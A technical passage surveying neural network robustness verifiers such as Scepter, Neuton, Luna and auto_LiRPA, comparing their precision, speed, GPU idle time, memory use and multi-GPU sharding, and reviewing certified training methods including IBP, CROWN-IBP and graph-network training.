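A comparison of two separately written programs always reflects both the method and the quality of the code. Singh and colleagues largely avoided this problem by generating eight analyses with the same compiler, Neuton. They tested the analyses on 32 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks using four cores of a Xeon machine, without a GPU. The perturbation radii ranged from 0.004 to 0.2 on MNIST and from 0.00004 to 0.004 on CIFAR-10.

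Precision here means the share of robustness properties that an analysis proves. The times are geometric means for a batch of ten images. The geometric mean of n values is the n-th root of their product, so a network that takes twice as long and one that takes half as long cancel out.

| Analysis | Mean precision | Time for ten images |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 23% | 0.07 s |
| ZID | 51% | 0.59 s |
| ReuseCert | 53% | 1.57 s |
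| SkipPoly | 74% | 2.44 s |
| DeepPoly | 74% | 2.75 s |
| PolyZono | 74% | 4.36 s |

DeepPoly proves about three times as many properties as IBP and takes about 40 times as long. ZID, the mixture of all three domains, is the most useful compromise in the table, taking about a fifth of DeepPoly's time. ReuseCert takes nearly three times as long as ZID for two more percentage points. ZID's speed advantage over DeepPoly grows with the size of the network. On the CIFAR-10 ConvBig, ZID took 1.55 seconds and DeepPoly took 52. However, ZID crashed on one residual network in these runs, and its mean time excludes that network.

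PolyZono keeps a zonotope and polyhedral bounds for every neuron and uses the tighter of the two. In theory this can prove more than either domain alone, but on these 32 networks it was exactly as precise as DeepPoly and slower on every one. CROWN-IBP (0.41 seconds) and DeepZ (1.11 seconds) were both faster than DeepPoly, but CROWN-IBP was far less precise on most networks.

SkipPoly's small lead over DeepPoly comes mostly from averaging over different sets of networks. SkipPoly exceeded the 200-second limit on the MNIST network ConvSuper, so its mean covers only the other 31 networks, while DeepPoly's includes 69.6 seconds for ConvSuper. Over the 31 networks that both completed, the means are 2.44 and 2.48 seconds. The similar times are consistent with the algebra, since SkipPoly only regroups the same multiplications. With the larger batches that Singh and colleagues used for their main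 comparison, SkipPoly was at least as fast as DeepPoly on 16 of the 32 networks.

The experiments also varied p, the depth of backsubstitution in DeepPolyₚ. On some networks, increasing p did not improve precision, so interval bounds would have been enough, while on others precision kept rising up to the full depth. Stopping at the right layer made the analysis up to 139 times faster without losing any proofs. But the right layer differed even between networks with the same kind of training, so a user would have to find it by trial and error.

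#### Neuton against hand-written libraries

For the established analyses, Singh and colleagues also timed the existing libraries auto_LiRPA, ERAN and IVAN on the same CPU. IVAN is a library for rechecking networks after small changes. When running DeepPoly, Neuton was on average 13 times as fast as ERAN and 7.5 times as fast as IVAN, but only 0.73 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. The ERAN average covers just 17 networks, because ERAN timed out or failed on the others.

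The choice of average matters in some of these comparisons. For IBP, Neuton's speed relative to IVAN has an arithmetic mean of 2.7, a geometric mean of 1.1 and a median of 0.60. Neuton was therefore "2.7 times faster" on average but slower on more than half of the networks. IVAN's times on individual networks may explain this. It took between 0.02 and 0.15 seconds on the MNIST networks and between 0.63 and 0.71 seconds on all 14 CIFAR-10 networks, whatever their size. A fixed overhead of about 0.6 seconds that has little to do with computing intervals, perhaps for loading data, would produce this pattern.

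### Luna and start-up time

Fixed overhead matters even more in the comparison between Luna and auto_LiRPA. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++, whereas auto_LiRPA runs in Python. They tested both programs on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. Both ran α-CROWN, which improves CROWN's relaxation slopes by gradient descent, for 20 steps at the same learning rate. The CPU runs used 40 cores, and the GPU runs added an NVIDIA A100 with 80 GB of memory. The table lists average times per problem for five of the benchmarks.

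| Benchmark | Weights | Luna, CPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 0.47 s | 5.10 s | 2.27 s | 8.38 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 1.41 s | 6.19 s | 3.94 s | 13.06 s |
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 0.1–1.5 million | 4.26 s | 5.30 s | 2.80 s | 7.70 s |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 44.88 s | 136.59 s | 13.32 s | 25.37 s |
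| TLL (two-level lattice networks) | up to 67 million | 18.63 s | 45.03 s | 14.45 s | 21.22 s |

Luna had the lower average runtime on all 11 benchmarks and on both devices. But LeCates and Wu also timed the two programs on networks so small that the analysis itself took almost no time. Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8 seconds, most of which was spent starting Python and PyTorch. This difference explains almost the whole gap on safeNLP.

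Subtracting these start-up times from the CPU averages would reverse the order on five of the 11 benchmarks. On MalBeWare, Luna would then take about 3.7 seconds and auto_LiRPA 0.5. The correction is rough, because loading a larger network may take longer. It hardly matters on the largest problems, and Luna keeps a clear lead on CIFAR-100 and TLL. Luna saves the full start-up time on every problem if the user starts a new process for each one, but only once if a single process analyses thousands of regions.

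The later Scepter tests provide a check, since their times are far too short to include program startup. They suggest that Luna is about twice as fast as auto_LiRPA for IBP, CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly with early termination, but the two took nearly the same time for CROWN-IBP on ResNet50 (408 and 434 ms). The tests did not include α-CROWN.

The table also shows that a GPU can slow an analysis down. Luna's average time was lower without the GPU on six of the 11 benchmarks, and auto_LiRPA's on nine. A network with a few thousand weights requires too little arithmetic for the GPU's speed to make up for the time spent preparing the GPU and sending it work.

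Precision differed much less than speed. On the GPU, Luna's output intervals were on average narrower on six benchmarks, equally wide on four and slightly wider on one. The largest difference was about 10%. Since both programs optimise the same family of bounds, the differences come from details such as how they update the bounds of hidden neurons between steps.

### Scepter on 44 networks

Singh and colleagues compared Scepter, which prepares Neuton's analyses in advance for one architecture, with six other systems on 44 networks: 28 small (fewer than 10,000 neurons), seven medium (up to 100,000), seven large (up to a million), and two larger still. The GPU runs had a 1,000-second limit and used an 80 GB A100. The CPU runs used four cores of the same kind of Xeon machine as the Neuton tests and left out the two largest networks.

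For DeepPoly, the table gives the other system's time divided by Scepter's, as a geometric mean over the networks that both completed.

| Compared with | Small, GPU | Medium, GPU | Large, GPU | All, GPU | All, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 32.0 | 25.8 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 5.58 |
| auto_LiRPA | 8.48 | 2.87 | 1.95 | 5.69 | 2.04 |
| GPUPoly | 6.02 | 6.61 | 9.32 | 6.57 | no CPU version |
| IVAN | 22.3 | none completed | none completed | 22.3 | 19.7 |
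| ERAN | no GPU version | no GPU version | no GPU version | no GPU version | 87.4 |

The overall gain of 5.69 over auto_LiRPA mostly reflects small networks, which make up 28 of the 41 networks that both systems completed. Giving the three size groups equal weight would lower it to about 3.6. For the six large networks of those 41, the gain is 1.95.

Scepter's speedup also shrinks on larger networks in the other analyses. For CROWN-IBP on a normally trained MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons, Scepter took 0.07 ms per image and auto_LiRPA 3.97 ms, a ratio of 57. On the much larger VGG-16, the times were 2.4 and 3.0 seconds, a ratio of 1.26. Scepter saves time on choosing and preparing operations but not on the arithmetic, which takes up a larger share of the total as the matrices grow.

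Scepter's speedup over GPUPoly does not shrink as networks grow, but part of it arises because GPUPoly, unlike Scepter, performs extra operations to protect its bounds against rounding errors. GPUPoly also normally uses early termination. When both programs use it, Scepter's overall speedup falls from 6.57 times to 3.54 times, and on medium networks it is 1.75 times.

Scepter was not the fastest system in every test. IVAN was about 10 to 16% faster for IBP on two fully connected networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Most of the running time on both networks goes to dense matrix products, which IVAN's simpler code handles well enough.

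The measured times also exclude generating and compiling code for a new architecture. For IBP on the smallest network, Scepter took 0.0167 ms per image, or 1.7 ms for a batch of 100, which is too short to include those steps. The speed-ups therefore apply to users who analyse many images or regions with the same architecture. Someone who wants a single bound for a new network would gain less, and might lose time.

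### Separating the code from the device

Scepter's CPU runs help to show how much of a speed-up comes from the GPU and how much from better code, which the GPUPoly comparison left open. If one program is five times as fast as another on a CPU, and both gain equally from moving to a GPU, the first will also be five times as fast on the GPU. If its lead is larger on the GPU, it makes better use of the GPU, and dividing the GPU speed ratio by the CPU speed ratio gives the size of this effect.

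Scepter's speedup over Neuton grew from 5.58 times on the CPU to 30.7 times on the GPU. Scepter therefore gained about 5.5 times as much from the GPU as Neuton did, 2.8 times as much as auto_LiRPA, and only 1.1 times as much as IVAN. These are estimates, since the sets of completed networks differ slightly between the devices. They fit Singh and colleagues' explanation that Neuton's GPU often sits idle while the CPU determines the next step.

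On large networks, Scepter's GPU speedup over auto_LiRPA (1.95×) is about the same as its CPU speedup across all network sizes (2.04×). This is probably because large matrices keep the GPU busy in both programs, leaving only the advantage that Scepter's code has on any device.

Better code can make analysis much faster without any change of hardware. On the same four CPU cores, Scepter ran DeepPoly 87 times as fast as ERAN. Part of the gap is again due to safe rounding, which ERAN's DeepPoly includes, and part to Scepter's analysing images in batches, while ERAN takes one at a time. Still, the gap is large enough to doubt that the GPU accounts for all of GPUPoly's thousandfold gain over ERAN's CPU code.

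The effect of moving from CPU to GPU depends strongly on the analysis. Both papers report Neuton's times for the same networks and batch sizes, one on four CPU cores and the other on the A100. They give the following times per image for two normally trained MNIST networks.

| Network | Analysis | Four CPU cores | A100 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 500 | CROWN-IBP | 10.9 ms | 3.29 ms | 3.3 |
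| 6 × 500 | DeepZ | 105 ms | 2.69 ms | 39 |
| 4 × 1024 | CROWN-IBP | 4.5 ms | 1.57 ms | 2.9 |
| 4 × 1024 | DeepZ | 70.7 ms | 1.39 ms | 51 |

DeepZ spends its time on large matrix products, which suit a GPU. CROWN-IBP does far less arithmetic, so it spends most of its time preparing operations, and a faster processor hardly shortens that time. DeepZ took 10 to 16 times as long as CROWN-IBP on the CPU, but less time on the GPU. An algorithm that needs few multiplications is therefore not necessarily the fastest on a GPU. The two sets of runs come from different versions of the experiments, so small differences between the gains mean little.

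### Missing runs and undecided properties

Every mean ratio in these comparisons covers only networks that both systems completed, which usually understates the lead of the more scalable system. The ratio of 22.3 between IVAN and Scepter covers only 26 small networks because IVAN completed DeepPoly on no larger ones. The average over auto_LiRPA leaves out three networks on which auto_LiRPA failed, including ResNet50 and VGG-16. Excluding networks can also favour the weaker method, as it did when SkipPoly's mean excluded its slowest network.

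Missing runs can also distort comparisons of precision. On Metaroom, one of the competition benchmarks, LeCates and Wu report that Luna's output intervals had an average width of 0.16 on the CPU and 12.78 on the GPU. The device should barely affect the bounds. But auto_LiRPA timed out on five of the 100 problems on the CPU, so the CPU averages for both programs exclude those five, while the GPU averages include them. If Luna's bounds on the other 95 problems were the same on both devices, its intervals on the five excluded problems must have had an average width of about 250.

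LeCates and Wu count a problem as finished if the program returns bounds within 300 seconds, even when the answer is "unknown". Both programs finished all problems on the GPU, but this does not show how many properties either could prove. Narrower intervals do not show this either. A verifier needs the lower bound on a score difference to be positive, so an interval that shrinks from [−9, 9] to [−1, 1] still leaves the property undecided.

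DeepPoly's running time is an especially poor guide to its usefulness, because without early termination the program performs nearly the same multiplications for any radius ε. A tester can shrink ε until the proof succeeds and report about the same time. For the PGD-trained ResNet18, Müller and colleagues used a radius of 1/500, while Singh and colleagues used 0.00004 in the Scepter tests, which is 50 times smaller and about a hundredth of one brightness step. At either radius, the region around an ordinary 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, so the proofs cover only changes too fine for such an image file to store, such as small errors introduced when a program rescales the pixels.

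## Memory and idle-time measurements on very large networks

Running time includes the time a GPU spends calculating and the time it spends waiting for instructions. Singh and colleagues measured the waiting separately by profiling Scepter and its GPU competitors in additional runs. They counted a GPU as idle whenever it was not calculating, copying data or setting memory.

The table gives the results for DeepPoly. Each ratio is the geometric mean of the other system's figure divided by Scepter's. The copy counts are the other system's medians per batch. Scepter's medians were 0 copies from GPU to CPU and 14 to 16 from CPU to GPU.

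| Compared with | Networks profiled | Idle time | Transfer time | Copies, GPU to CPU | Copies, CPU to GPU | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 38 | 128 | 2.34 | 127 | 35 | 3.14 |
| auto_LiRPA | 41 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 281 | 77 | 1.40 |
| GPUPoly | 41 | 3.52 | 2.69 | 100 | 208 | not compared |
| IVAN | 26 | 2.74 | 2.83 | 6 | 41 | 11.2 |

### Why the GPU waits

A program running on the CPU puts operations in a queue, and the GPU carries them out in order. The GPU stays busy as long as the CPU can fill the queue in advance. If the CPU needs 90 microseconds to prepare an operation that the GPU finishes in 10, the queue keeps running empty and the GPU is idle about 89% of the time.

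The CPU cannot work ahead when its next choice depends on a number the GPU is still computing, as in Neuton's search for non-zero coefficients. It has to wait for the current multiplication to finish, copy the result, test it and then send the next multiplication. The result may be tiny and take almost no time to copy, but the GPU is idle until the next operation arrives. Scepter makes these choices in advance, so its median number of copies to the CPU is zero. With early termination the median is 5, because the program still has to read which neurons are unstable.

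Slow preparation seems to contribute to GPU idle time at least as much as reading results does. For IBP and DeepZ, Neuton made a median of one copy to the CPU per batch, yet it left the GPU idle 13 times as long as Scepter did for IBP and 50 times as long for DeepZ. For DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA made more than twice as many copies as Neuton but had a much smaller idle-time ratio.

Singh and colleagues applied PyTorch's general-purpose compiler, torch.compile, to Neuton's analyses on ten networks. Every analysis ran at least 2.2 times slower, because the compiler could not separate the arithmetic from the decisions around it. Making those decisions in advance made DeepPoly 10.6 times faster, and compiling the resulting program made it a further 1.8 times faster.

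The paper gives ratios of idle time but not the share of each run that was idle. That share can be roughly estimated because Scepter ran DeepPoly about 31 times as fast as Neuton. If the GPU spent the same time calculating in both programs, it was idle for about 97% of Neuton's run time and 23% of Scepter's. Most of the networks behind these averages are small, so preparation takes up an unusually large part of the run time.

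*Veriphi* (2026) profiles 6 hours and 44 minutes of training and verification in a pipeline built on auto_LiRPA. GPU calculations took 25.75% of the time, and synchronisation between CPU and GPU, which the paper equates with data transfer, took 6.23%. The paper interprets the second figure as minimal overhead, which is doubtful because a short transfer time does not rule out long waits. Neuton's transfer time was 2.34 times Scepter's, but its idle time was 128 times Scepter's. The four categories in the *Veriphi* profile also total only 63%, leaving more than a third of the time unexplained.

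### Where the memory savings come from

Scepter saves memory mainly in analyses that use large coefficient matrices. For IBP, which uses none, Scepter's peak memory was almost the same as auto_LiRPA's, and Neuton's was 1.23 times Scepter's. For DeepZ, Neuton's was 4.61 times Scepter's. These averages again exclude networks that the other system could not finish analyzing.

Part of the memory saving comes from processing groups of rows one after another. This works only if the program takes each group through every step to its final numeric bounds. It can then keep two numbers per neuron and free the long rows of coefficients. If it split only a single multiplication into groups and then reassembled the full result, it would still need to store the whole matrix.

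Scepter sets the size of the groups from a memory budget, but the analysis can still exceed that budget. The memory estimate counts newly created tensors but omits some tensors already in memory and temporary ones that the compiler adds. Breaking the program into smaller regions can also slow the analysis, because the compiler cannot combine operations across region boundaries.

### DeepPoly on ResNet50 and VGG-16

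Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis within the 1,000-second limit on the two largest networks tested. The table also includes three runs on smaller networks. Every run analysed one image at a time.

| Network | Dataset | Neurons | ε | DeepPoly | DeepPoly with early termination | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-medium | TinyImageNet | 172,296 | 0.00392 | 2.0 s | 0.084 s | 0.033 s |
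| ResNet18 (PGD) | CIFAR-10 | 558,080 | 0.00004 | 8.4 s | 5.0 s | 0.089 s |
| ResNet34 (DiffAI) | CIFAR-10 | 967,680 | 0.001 | 45.5 s | 0.30 s | 0.13 s |
| ResNet50 (PGD) | CIFAR-10 | 2,940,928 | 0.00004 | 189.9 s | 98.9 s | 0.16 s |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 13,555,712 | 0.000075 | 908.5 s | 509.4 s | 2.4 s |

The two largest runs differ greatly in input size, as can be inferred from their datasets, which are all the paper gives to identify the inputs. The ResNet50 in this run takes CIFAR-10 images and so has only 3,072 inputs, unlike the ImageNet version used earlier to calculate the size of a dense matrix. VGG-16, which comes from the verification competition, takes images of ordinary ImageNet size and has 150,528 inputs.

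Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" networks, but they do not report how many images or properties it proved on either. The table therefore shows that Scepter can compute the bounds, but not how often they are tight enough to be useful. The radii are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius for VGG-16 is about a fiftieth of one brightness step.

None of the other systems completed plain DeepPoly on these two networks, although GPUPoly completed ResNet50 in 664 seconds with early termination. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of GPU memory on ResNet50 and exceeded the time limit on VGG-16. Unlike DeepPoly, it also optimises the relaxation slopes and splits unsolved problems. But plain DeepPoly in auto_LiRPA, the library it is built on, also failed on ResNet50, so these additional steps are probably not the only obstacle.

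Early termination made DeepPoly about 150 times faster on the ResNet34 trained with DiffAI, but less than twice as fast on ResNet50 and VGG-16. CROWN-IBP was almost 400 times faster than DeepPoly on VGG-16. ReuseCert, which loses some precision by reusing saved expressions, finished ResNet50 in 2.5 seconds but did not complete VGG-16.

Time now limits the analysis as much as memory does. The VGG-16 run used 91% of the time allowed, and analysing 10,000 images at that rate would take one GPU about 105 days.

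### Splitting a layer between GPUs

When an analysis does not fit on one GPU, developers can spread it over several. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two methods used to train large models for use in auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN. They tested both methods on two NVIDIA A40 GPUs with 48 GB each. They rejected pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a few consecutive layers, because every backward pass has to go through all the layers.

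Tensor parallelism divides the calculation itself among GPUs. In a pair of affine layers, each GPU stores only the weights into and out of half of the hidden neurons, and the matching half of the coefficient matrix. At the end of the pair, the GPUs use an AllReduce operation to add up their partial results and give every GPU the total.

The small example network can be divided in this way, with r₁ on one GPU and r₂ on the other. To find the upper bound on y, the GPUs calculate:

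- on the first GPU, r₁ ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1
- on the second GPU, r₂ ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1
- after AllReduce, y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The GPUs have to exchange coefficients because x₂ cancels only when they add the two expressions. If each GPU substituted numbers first, it would get a bound of 2, and the sum would be 4, the same as with interval arithmetic.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the memory savings from using two GPUs instead of one on a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and a single output. The hidden layer's weights alone take about 4 GB. They ran CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs, so storing one number per hidden neuron for each input takes another 2.1 GB, and the analysis needs several such arrays. Peak memory was 26.8 GB on one GPU and 13.5 GB per GPU on two, a reduction by a factor of 1.985. The factor is slightly below 2 because both GPUs store the inputs and some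 communication buffers.

In deeper networks, this version of tensor parallelism makes the bounds much looser. Backsubstituting the inputs of the ReLUs inside a divided pair would require communication at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for them instead. They compared the results with CROWN on one GPU, using networks with layers of 256 neurons:

| Divided pairs of layers | Largest difference in an output bound |
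|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.0000001 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 792 |

With one pair, the substituted bounds belong to the first hidden layer, where intervals are already exact. With three pairs, the bounds are still sound but too loose for most proofs, since a score difference that CROWN bounds below by 5 could get a lower bound of −787. The substituted intervals cause this loss of precision, so a program that communicated more often could avoid much of it.

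### Sharing only the weights

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) splits the storage of the weights across GPUs, but not the calculation. Each GPU permanently stores a share of every weight matrix. Just before a layer is needed, an operation called AllGather assembles its full weight matrix on every GPU, and the program frees it straight afterwards. Each GPU performs the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, on complete coefficient matrices. In all eight correctness tests, the bounds were identical to the last bit.

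Suppose a network has d layers of width h, and C coefficient matrices of the same size are in memory at once. With P GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak number of entries per GPU as follows:

- one GPU: (d + C)h²
- tensor parallelism: (d + C)h²/P
- FSDP: (d/P + 1 + C)h²

The extra 1 is the weight matrix currently in use. For four layers, two GPUs and C = 1, FSDP lowers the total from 5h² to 4h², a saving of 20%. Adding GPUs would shrink only the d/P term, so the saving could not exceed 60%.

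The measured savings were larger than this estimate. The size of the weights in the table is calculated as if every layer were square, which slightly overstates it.

| Network | Weights | Peak, one GPU | Peak per GPU with FSDP | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 | 0.27 GB | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 4 layers of 8,192 | 1.07 GB | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 | 0.54 GB | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

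Dividing the weights cannot explain most of these savings. For the last network, storing half of the weights on each GPU saves at most 0.27 GB, but peak memory fell by 6.5 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest to other buffers, including some that auto_LiRPA allocates while building its description of the network and that the FSDP version avoids. If so, changing the single-GPU program might save much of the same memory. On networks with layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer, peak memory barely fell.

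FSDP saved almost no memory in complete verification, where the relaxation slopes usually take the most space. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes separately for each neuron, property and subproblem, and stores them in alpha tensors. For a digit classifier with only 1.5 MB of weights, these tensors took about 1.5 GB when the program processed 4,096 subproblems at once. Peak memory was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two GPUs with FSDP, because communication needed more memory than dividing the weights saved. On the larger of two residual networks for CIFAR-100, the slopes took more than 4 GB of a 4.6 GB peak, and FSDP again increased the total slightly.

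In an early version of this comparison, FSDP appeared to be 27 times better. The single-GPU program enlarged its batches automatically while the FSDP program used a fixed batch size, so the two did different amounts of work. The advantage disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that makes both programs process the same subproblems.

No running times are reported for either method. FSDP in this form cannot be expected to speed up an analysis, because both GPUs repeat the same multiplications and also have to exchange weights. It would also save little memory on VGG-16, because the network's 138 million weights take up about 0.55 GB, less than 1% of an A100's memory, while the coefficient matrices can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

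Dividing the rows of those matrices between GPUs would address the larger problem. Because the rows are independent, each GPU could keep a full copy of the weights and backsubstitute its own share, and the GPUs would only need to exchange the finished l and u after each layer. Neither paper tests this.

### Larger inputs and transformers

The competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe include some problems with even larger inputs, but image size can overstate a problem's difficulty. The 18 VGG-16 problems range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. A method that stores one noise variable per changed value starts with very few columns for a single pixel and 150,528 for the whole image. A result on "ImageNet-size images" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many values may change.

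The aerospace benchmark has 1.2 million inputs, the most in the competition, but only six problems, with a combined time limit of six hours. The competition's GPUs have 16 or 24 GB of memory, far less than the A100 that Scepter used for VGG-16.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are still much smaller in these tests. They are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply varying quantities together instead of only taking weighted sums with fixed weights. The competition's two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 weights. By comparison, ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers and about 86 million weights. The benchmark's designers also replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed affine operation after training.

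Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran the two-layer transformer with FSDP. They first had to correct three operations in auto_LiRPA that fixed the batch size at 1 and failed when branch and bound created more subproblems. The run processed 78 subproblems in ten rounds and produced the same bounds as on one GPU. The transformer's weights take 0.3 MB, but peak memory was 1,020 MB on each GPU.

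## Training experiments that use gradients through the analysis

The methods described so far keep the network fixed and use more computation to tighten the bounds. Developers can also change the network until bounds that take little computation are tight enough. The bounds are differentiable almost everywhere, so developers can do this with the same gradient descent that trains the classifier.

### From bounds to a loss

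Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss. For an image with correct label t, let mⱼ be the margin over another label j, the score of t minus the score of j. The loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)),

summed over all the other labels. It is close to 0 when every margin is large, and it grows when any margin becomes negative.

Robust training should ideally minimise the largest loss on any input in the region, but computing this exactly is as hard as verification. Certified training instead replaces each margin with the lower bound from the analysis. Since the loss falls as margins rise, the resulting loss is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss, because it uses the loss at a single input found by an attack such as PGD.

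The example network shows how a gradient step works. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a fixed score of 2.5 and the only other label the score y. The classifier is robust on the square because y never exceeds 2, but backsubstitution proves only that y ≤ 3. With that bound, the worst-case margin is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the loss is ln(1 + e^0.5) = 0.974.

Now write the output as y = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂, with both weights currently 1. For non-negative weights, backsubstitution gives y ≤ v₁ + v₂ + max(v₁, v₂). One step with a learning rate of 0.2 runs as follows:

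- The loss rises by 0.622 per unit of the bound.
- The bound rises by 1.5 per unit of either weight. The two weights are equal, so this is a kink, where PyTorch returns the average of the slopes 1 and 2.
- Each weight has the gradient 0.622 × 1.5 = 0.934, so it falls from 1 to 0.813.

The new bound is 3 × 0.813 = 2.44, which proves the property, and the loss falls to 0.664. The network now computes a different function, whose true maximum is 1.63 instead of 2, but the analysis is no more precise than before. Full training also updates the first layer, whose gradients pass through l, u and the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU.

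With interval bounds, y ≤ 2v₁ + 2v₂, so equal weights have to fall to 0.625 before the proof succeeds. With backsubstitution, they only have to fall to 0.833. The looser analysis therefore forces a larger change on a network that was already robust.

### DiffAI, IBP and CROWN-IBP

In 2018, Mirman and colleagues used DiffAI to train networks with gradients through the analysis. They used several domains, including the hybrid zonotope. In a 2019 paper on residual networks, they extended the system to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100.

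Gowal and colleagues trained with plain intervals, but they had to introduce the intervals slowly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the schedule. The radius starts at 0, where the box is a single point and the certified loss equals the ordinary one, and grows to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data. Meanwhile the loss changes gradually from the ordinary to the certified one:

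κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss), with κ falling from 1 to 0.

Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule in 2021 with a new weight initialisation, an extra penalty term and batch normalisation. The initialisation stops the intervals from growing explosively through the layers at the start of training.

CROWN-IBP training starts with the bounds of the CROWN-IBP analysis and gradually moves to plain interval bounds, with a second weight, β, controlling the change. The backward pass needs one row for each wrong label, which means nine rows for CIFAR-10 but 199 for TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. In 2020, Xu and colleagues, who developed auto_LiRPA, avoided this extra computation with loss fusion, which treats the cross-entropy as the last operation of the network and bounds the loss itself. The network then has a single output, so one row is enough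 for any number of labels, and the amount of computation is of the same order as for IBP. Loss fusion may produce worse networks, since Kaulen and colleagues generally got better CIFAR-10 networks without it.

These older methods were better than their published results suggested. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark and let an optimiser choose the settings. Theypared results by standard accuracy and certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the 2020 CROWN-IBP paper reported 71.5% standard accuracy and 54.0% certified accuracy. Retuning raised these to 76.8% and 59.9%. Part of the gain came from restoring the gradual change from ordinary to certified loss, which later work had dropped.

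### The graph-network study

Chen and colleagues also used their polyhedral analysis of graph networks for training. Three operators update the bounds, which they write directly over the input features:

- Graph convolution adds the neighbours' bounds with non-negative weights, so lower bounds combine only with lower bounds. It appends columns to the coefficient matrices for features that enter the calculation for the first time.
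- A weighted sum treats positive and negative weights separately, as backsubstitution does with coefficients.
- The ReLU operator uses DeepPoly's two lines, but takes l and u from an interval analysis.

CROWN-IBP divides the work in the same way. The interval step has two versions. TopK adds up the most damaging flips that the limits allow, while Max is faster but gives looser bounds.

Chen and colleagues ran tests on three citation graphs, two with about 3,000 papers each and PubMed with about 19,000. An adversary could flip up to 1% of each node's features, with a limit on total flips that ranged from 1 to 50. The table gives the percentage of nodes certified against 1 and 10 flips. "Dual" is an earlier method based on dual optimisation.

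| Method | Citeseer, 1 | Citeseer, 10 | Cora, 1 | Cora, 10 | PubMed, 1 | PubMed, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 75.8 | 2.1 | 86.4 | 13.7 | 73.7 | 2.2 |
| Dual | 86.9 | 21.4 | 93.7 | 55.0 | 85.0 | 12.9 |
| Polyhedral, Max | 87.0 | 18.7 | 93.7 | 51.4 | 85.3 | 9.2 |
| Polyhedral, TopK | 87.0 | 21.6 | 93.7 | 55.2 | 85.3 | 13.6 |

The polyhedral bounds are far tighter than interval bounds, but the best version beats the dual method by less than one percentage point. When a proof fails, the flips the analysis used to compute the lowest margin serve as a candidate counterexample. If these flips change the real network's label, the node is not robust. Averaged over all the limits, TopK left about 4% of nodes undecided on Citeseer, 9% on Cora and 12% on PubMed, nearly the same as the dual method.

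The gain in speed was clearer, with both polyhedral versions running faster than the dual method on one RTX A6000 GPU. From Citeseer to PubMed, running time increased by a factor of about 3 for the polyhedral versions and more than 6 for the dual method. Interval analysis was the fastest, but it produces no counterexamples.

An adversary who must use one set of flips against the whole graph is much weaker than one who can choose different flips for each node. On Citeseer, neither method certified any node individually beyond 150 flips, but both guaranteed that some nodes would keep their labels after 1,000 shared flips. The polyhedral bounds gave the stronger guarantee in most of these tests.

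Chen and colleagues trained on 10% of the nodes with a limit of 12 flips. With a cross-entropy loss on the worst-case margins, the certified share rose from 26% to 54% on Citeseer, from 61% to 77% on Cora and from 23% to 80% on PubMed. Standard accuracy fell by at most about one point. Using a hinge loss, which ignores any margin above a threshold, and adding unlabelled nodes with the network's own predictions as targets raised the certified share to 78% on Citeseer and 91% on Cora.

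In 12 comparisons of certified robustness, networks trained with the dual method did clearly better than those trained with polyhedral bounds in three and about the same in the rest. However, TopK was too slow to run at every training step, so the polyhedral networks were trained with Max, which is looser than the dual method at 10 flips. Chen and colleagues suspect that missing gradients also contributed, since a lower line of slope 0 passes no gradient back to earlier layers, so some weights may hardly change.

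### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

For image classifiers, training with tighter bounds often leads to fewer proofs. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network by plotting the share of inputs certified against the perturbation radius and taking the area under the curve.

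| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | low |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | high |
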